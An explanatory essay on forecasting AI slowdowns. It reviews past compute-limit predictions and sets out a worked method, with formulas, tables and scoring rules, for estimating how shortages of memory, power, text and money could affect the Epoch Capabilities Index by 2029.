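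METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours matters because an evaluator who reports each new system as "at least 16 hours" will produce a flat line even if the systems keep improving rapidly. Combining many tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, postpones the problem, but somebody has to keep adding harder tests. Until the tests are hard enough to measure further improvement, a flat score is not evidence of either a plateau or continued progress.

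### Past forecasts of an AI slowdown

Several researchers and journalists have predicted that AI would slow down because compute or its benefits would run short. Some were right about the input, but their predictions about capability were much less accurate.

Neil Thompson and colleagues made an early forecast of this kind in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They analysed 1,058 research papers and found that progress in five areas, including image recognition and translation, depended heavily on compute. They concluded that relying on more compute was rapidly becoming unaffordable, so progress could continue only with much more efficient methods. In 2021 they estimated that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

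Progress on ImageNet was indeed slow. The best published error rate fell from about 11.5% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, although some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. For AI as a whole, neither prediction has held so far. Companies have spent far more than seemed affordable in 2020, and capability has kept rising. More efficient methods did arrive, as Thompson and colleagues had said would be necessary, but compute also grew rapidly.

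In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a more specific forecast, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). OpenAI had found that the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model on that trend line would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

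This prediction about compute held. The trend would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used roughly 1/900 of that. The forecast partly described a slowdown that had already begun, since Lohn and Musser pointed out that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute on the trend line in 2020. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes compute for the largest models as growing more slowly this decade than in most of the 2010s.

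Lohn and Musser's conclusion didn't depend on accurate price forecasts. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of a model would pass US economic output in May 2027, only 11 months later than if prices never fell. When an input grows 11-fold a year towards a fixed budget, even large errors in the assumptions change the date by only months. They also estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Both figures are less than twice those for the real GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published that model's size.

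Lohn and Musser's expectations for capability were less accurate. They thought better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for slower growth in compute, though they did not predict a plateau. They also expected developers to keep shifting from training ever larger general models to adapting them for particular uses, and advised governments to focus more on talent than on outspending rivals on compute. Instead, training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, general models kept improving, and time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The forecast is hard to score exactly because they named no measure of capability and no date by which its growth should slow.

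The reports of late 2024 were about what extra compute could achieve. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the initial training on text had levelled off. Many people took this to mean that AI progress had stalled.

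The narrower claim about the first stage of training looks at least partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been. Models without reasoning also improved less than half as fast on the ECI as the best models have since September 2024. But the claim that AI as a whole had hit a wall was wrong, because reasoning models used another stage of training to keep capability rising. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model two months before the reports appeared. The Information's article described the company's shift towards these models, so the full article gave less reason to expect a wall than the headlines did.

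The forecast that text would run out fared similarly. Demand grew about as predicted, but capability did not stall. To predict a shortage, a forecaster needs to know how fast demand is growing and roughly how much of the input is available. Predicting the shortage's effect on capability also requires knowing which workarounds will succeed, and reasoning models were not an obvious candidate when Lohn and Musser wrote.

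These forecasts can't show how often predictions of a slowdown fail, because people mostly remember the prominent ones. They also aren't fully independent, since Thompson gave Lohn and Musser feedback on their work. They cover only six years, during which companies could raise spending very quickly. Similar forecasts could do better once spending can no longer grow so fast.

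## Making the forecast, step by step

Past forecasters of an AI slowdown were often right that an input would run short but wrong about how the shortage would affect capability. It therefore helps to estimate separately whether an input will run short, whether a workaround will arrive in time, and how much slower progress will be without one. The example used here is a forecast of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of 2029. Numbers labelled "assumed" are judgements that another forecaster could replace, and the rest come from published estimates or are calculated from them.

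### 1. Choose a measure and a date

A good measure is published regularly and has no ceiling near its current level. The ECI meets both criteria better than any single benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 166 in September 2026 and has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 212 by 31 December 2029.

The forecaster should also define a stall in advance. Here a slowdown means a rise of 10 points a year or less during 2028 and 2029, and a plateau means a rise of 2 points a year or less. Both thresholds are assumed.

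### 2. Compare the growth needed with the growth available

Suppose a user takes a share s of the supply of some input and could get at most a share L. If the user's demand grows d-fold a year and supply grows g-fold, the share after t years is s·(d/g)^t. It reaches L after

t = ln(L/s) / ln(d/g)

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. It also finds that new AI computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's compute doubles every year. If that share starts at 2% and can reach at most half (both assumed), it hits the limit in ln 25/ln 2, or 4.6 years. If training compute grew fourfold a year instead, this would take 6.8 years, and if it grew sixfold, 3.7. The starting share matters less, since an error of a factor of two moves the date by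 only a year.

A whole company may reach its limit sooner, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 were about 11% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The same formula gives dates for other inputs:

| Input and user | Share used | Demand growth per year | Supply growth per year | Largest possible share | Limit reached |
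|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, OpenAI | 11%, end of 2025 | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | a third (assumed) | spring 2028 |
| US data-centre power, OpenAI | 4%, end of 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.15-fold (assumed) | a third (assumed) | autumn 2028 |
| Public text, largest dataset | 5%, 2024 | 2-fold | 1.03-fold | all | late 2028 |
| Operating cash flow, five cloud companies | nearly all, mid-2026 | 1.7-fold | 1.23-fold | all (assumed) | third quarter of 2026 |

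These dates are rough. If the world's compute grows threefold a year, as it did in 2025, OpenAI reaches a third of it in late 2029 instead of spring 2028. The last row shows that reaching a limit doesn't have to stop growth, since the cloud companies can borrow or sell shares.

A forecast needs more than the growth rate of each input. A teaching calculator from Stanford treats the slowest-growing input as the bottleneck. With its default numbers, the bottleneck is electricity, and usable computing power grows by only 15% a year. Actual growth has been far higher because AI companies started with a small share of the power supply and could take more of it.

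### 3. Judge how easily something else can replace the input

AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but not for much longer. AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, which includes high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast by the analyst firm Counterpoint that production capacity will grow by 50% by 2028.

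Even if AI companies bought all the memory, their supply would grow only 1.5/0.7, or 2.1-fold, in two years, which is 46% a year. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise 6.25-fold in that time, so chips would have to do about 2.9 times as much computing with each unit of memory. Memory supply would grow faster than this if Counterpoint's figure counts silicon wafers, because engineers keep fitting more memory on each wafer.

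Suppose designers raise the computing done per unit of memory by 40% a year. The world's computing power could then roughly double each year. Once a company had reached its largest possible share of that power, its own computing power could grow no faster than the world's.

The other inputs are easier to replace. Companies can build their own gas-fired power plants at a moderate extra cost, borrow when cash runs short, and train models on problems with checkable answers when they run out of text.

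### 4. Estimate the chance that a workaround arrives in time

The best way to estimate when a workaround will be ready depends on what it still needs. If engineers only have to build factories, the construction schedule is the best guide. According to the Hindustan Times article, the memory shortage is expected to last at least until new factories open in 2028, and SK Hynix's finance chief expects supply to stay tight through 2030. New factories are therefore unlikely to prevent a shortage at the start of 2028, though they could shorten it.

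A discovery has no schedule. The simplest assumption is that it has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median wait is w years, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/w)

With one year left, this gives a 50% chance if the median wait, w, is one year, 21% if it is three years and 6% if it is eleven, the time chemists took to find a good way to fix nitrogen after Crookes' warning. The forecaster can choose w from similar past cases, but should count only workarounds large enough to fill most of the shortfall.

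Forecasters can also easily count a workaround twice. If the trend in algorithmic progress already includes ordinary gains in data efficiency, the same gains can't also count as the workaround for a text shortage. The example assumes an even chance of a workaround for each limit. That is generous for memory factories but reasonable for text, where reinforcement learning is already a partial workaround.

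### 5. Combine the limits

Three of the four dates in the table fall in 2028. If each date is as likely to be too early as too late, each of those three limits has less than an even chance of binding by the start of 2028. Suppose compute (including memory), electricity, text and money each have a 30% chance of binding by then. If they are independent, the chance that none binds is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one does is 76%. If each limit also has an even chance of being worked around in time, its chance of binding falls to 15%, and the chance that at least one binds falls to 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

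But the limits aren't independent. High-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafer capacity, as Engadget explains, and a surge in demand for AI strains chips, memory and electricity together. One way to represent this is to imagine two equally likely futures, a boom in which each limit has a 50% chance of binding and a quieter one in which each has a 10% chance. The average for each limit is still 30%, but the totals change:

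| How the limits are related | At least one binds | At least one binds despite workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 48% |
| 50% each in a boom, 10% otherwise | 64% | 43% |
| 60% each in a boom, 0% otherwise | 49% | 38% |
| All bind or none does, separate workarounds | 30% | 28% |
| All bind or none does, one shared workaround | 30% | 15% |

Money can have the opposite effect. If investors stop paying, companies order fewer chips, and a chip shortage becomes less likely. When one limit makes another less likely in this way, the chance that at least one binds is higher than if they were independent. After allowing for workarounds, it could be as high as 60% if no two limits ever bound together.

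The total also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the inputs. Eight independent limits at 30% each would give a total of 94%, but a forecaster who went from four limits to eight by listing memory, packaging and processors separately has mostly counted the same risk again. The example uses 43%, from the second row of the table.

### 6. Turn the limit into a growth rate

If OpenAI's compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the best ECI score would rise by 7 points a year instead of 14. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, it would rise by about 10 points.

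If the present trend continues, the best score will be about 184 at the end of 2027. If it then rises by 7 to 10 points a year, it will reach 198 to 204 by the end of 2029, compared with 212 if progress doesn't slow. This would be a slowdown by the definition in step 1, but far from a plateau.

A limit on money also works gradually. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI capped spending on a training run at a share of world output and used the formula

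actual spending = cap × (1 − e^(−v/cap))

where v is what developers would spend without a cap. If v is a tenth of the cap and then doubles, actual spending rises by 90%. If v equals the cap and then doubles, actual spending rises by only 37%, and the next doubling adds 14%. In the long run spending grows only as fast as the world economy, for which the model's central estimate was 1.9% a year.

### 7. Ask which rivals share the limit

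A worldwide memory shortage affects every developer, but not equally. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and export controls restrict their access to high-bandwidth memory. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about 8 ECI points behind the leading models in 2026, or roughly seven months at a rate of progress of 14 points a year.

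Suppose the leader slows to 7 points a year at the start of 2028. The result for a rival 8 points behind depends on what happens to the rival's own growth (all assumed):

| The rival's progress in 2028 and 2029 | Gap after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Retraces the leader's path seven months later | 4 points | 7 months |
| 7 points a year | 8 points | 14 months |
| 5 points a year | 12 points | 21 months |

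If leader and rival slow down equally and at the same time, the gap in points stays the same but the lag in time doubles, because the leader took longer to gain its last 8 points. Forecasters who predict that rivals will "catch up" or "fall behind" should therefore specify whether they mean the gap or the lag. Distillation and copying make the outcome in the first row more likely, while a memory shortage that hits Chinese companies hardest makes the outcome in the last row more likely.

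### Blending the result with the trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well plain trend extrapolation works. They took cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each year in a record, they estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

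In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, has a standard error of

K·√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster doesn't know the true trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the past data used to make it. Actual squared errors grew with τ as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

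The data include technologies whose trends broke, and the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that had not clearly improved over their whole record. This could have removed a technology that improved for a few years and then stalled, so the results may make the forecasts look more reliable than they are when a stall is possible.

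The formula was built for costs, but it can give a rough idea of the uncertainty in the ECI forecast. The data include eight quarterly changes since September 2024, and the forecast runs 13 quarters ahead. If we assume a typical shock of 2 points per quarter, the standard error is 2 × √(13 + 169/8), or 11.7 points. The squared error has to be doubled for real technologies, which raises the standard error to 16.5 points. The trend forecast for the end of 2029 is then 212, give or take 16.5, and the middle of the slowdown range is 201. The expected effect of the bottleneck is therefore 11 points, which is smaller than the trend forecast's standard error.

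Suppose the question is whether the best score will reach 205. With normally distributed errors, the chance is 66% if the trend continues and 40% if progress slows. Weighting these by the 57% and 43% chances from step 5 gives 55%. Averaging that with the 66% from the trend alone gives about 60%. Equal weights are a judgement, but it makes sense to lean back towards the trend because past trends already include the effects of many earlier bottlenecks, and people who predicted AI slowdowns have tended to underestimate workarounds.

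Averaging works best when the two forecasts make different mistakes, but two trend methods usually make similar ones. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. If two equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them cuts the typical error by under 3%, compared with 29% if the errors are uncorrelated. A study of inputs uses different information from a trend line, so including it in the average can reduce the error even when it is no more accurate by itself.

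Farmer and Lafond also show how to calculate the chance that one technology overtakes another. They divide the expected difference on the chosen date by its standard error. If we assume a standard error of 8 points, a rival expected to be 4 points behind has a 31% chance of being ahead, and one expected to be 12 points behind has a 7% chance.

### Signs to watch

Price usually reacts first. Revenue from DRAM rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, which is strong evidence of a shortage but doesn't show how much the shortage slows AI. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by only about 30% by May, Epoch AI reports, though many buyers were still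 paying for memory under older contracts.

An input's share of cost is a weaker sign, because a cheap part can hold up an expensive product, as packaging did in late 2024. When AI companies use a small share of an input's supply, as with advanced processors, they can still take capacity from other buyers. A large share is harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but manufacturers make it almost entirely for AI, so these companies would use most of it even if it were plentiful. The data also arrive late, because a factory makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

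Long delivery times show that buyers expect a shortage to last. SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and next-generation high-bandwidth memory through 2029, Hindustan Times reports, and sellers now ask customers to pay 25 to 30% in advance. Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need, so prepaid orders are more convincing than informal promises. But a full order book through 2029 doesn't prove that memory will be scarce then. Memory has a history of shortages followed by gluts, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of future overcapacity.

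Shrinking returns to the other inputs are closest to the definition of a bottleneck. With two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling one while the other stays fixed raises output by 33% at first, but by only 5% once the growing input has increased tenfold. In AI, a forecaster could check whether each doubling of compute adds fewer ECI points than the last. But benchmarks that have become too easy would produce the same pattern, and companies rarely disclose their training compute.

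Investment in substitutes shows that companies feel the limit and are trying to remove it. According to Engadget, a Samsung executive expects high-bandwidth memory to take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, compared with 20% in 2026. Such investment makes a workaround more likely, but the amount spent is a poor guide to when it will succeed, especially when the money goes to an unproven method rather than new factories.

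### Writing questions that can be scored

A forecasting question needs a number, a date, a named source and a rule for cases where the source changes. "Will AI progress stall by 2030?" has only a date. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, is much better. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

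That path passes through about 18 million chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then but that only about 16 million were running. The forecast was too low for chips sold but too high for chips running, so the question should have specified which to count.

For the ECI example, a forecaster could ask:

1. Will Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew less than threefold during 2028?
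2. If so, will the best ECI score rise by 10 points or less during 2029?
3. Will the best ECI score reach 205 by 31 December 2029, on the scale used in September 2026?

The second question is void if the answer to the first is no. Asking them separately shows whether the forecaster misjudged the input or its effect on capability.

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by forecasting 60%, but 0.33 by forecasting 90%.

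Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so even if 60% is exactly right, its expected advantage on one question is only 0.01. A single forecast can't show whether the method works. The forecaster needs dozens of questions about different inputs and dates, and should score plain trend extrapolation on the same questions to see whether studying the bottlenecks improved the forecasts.
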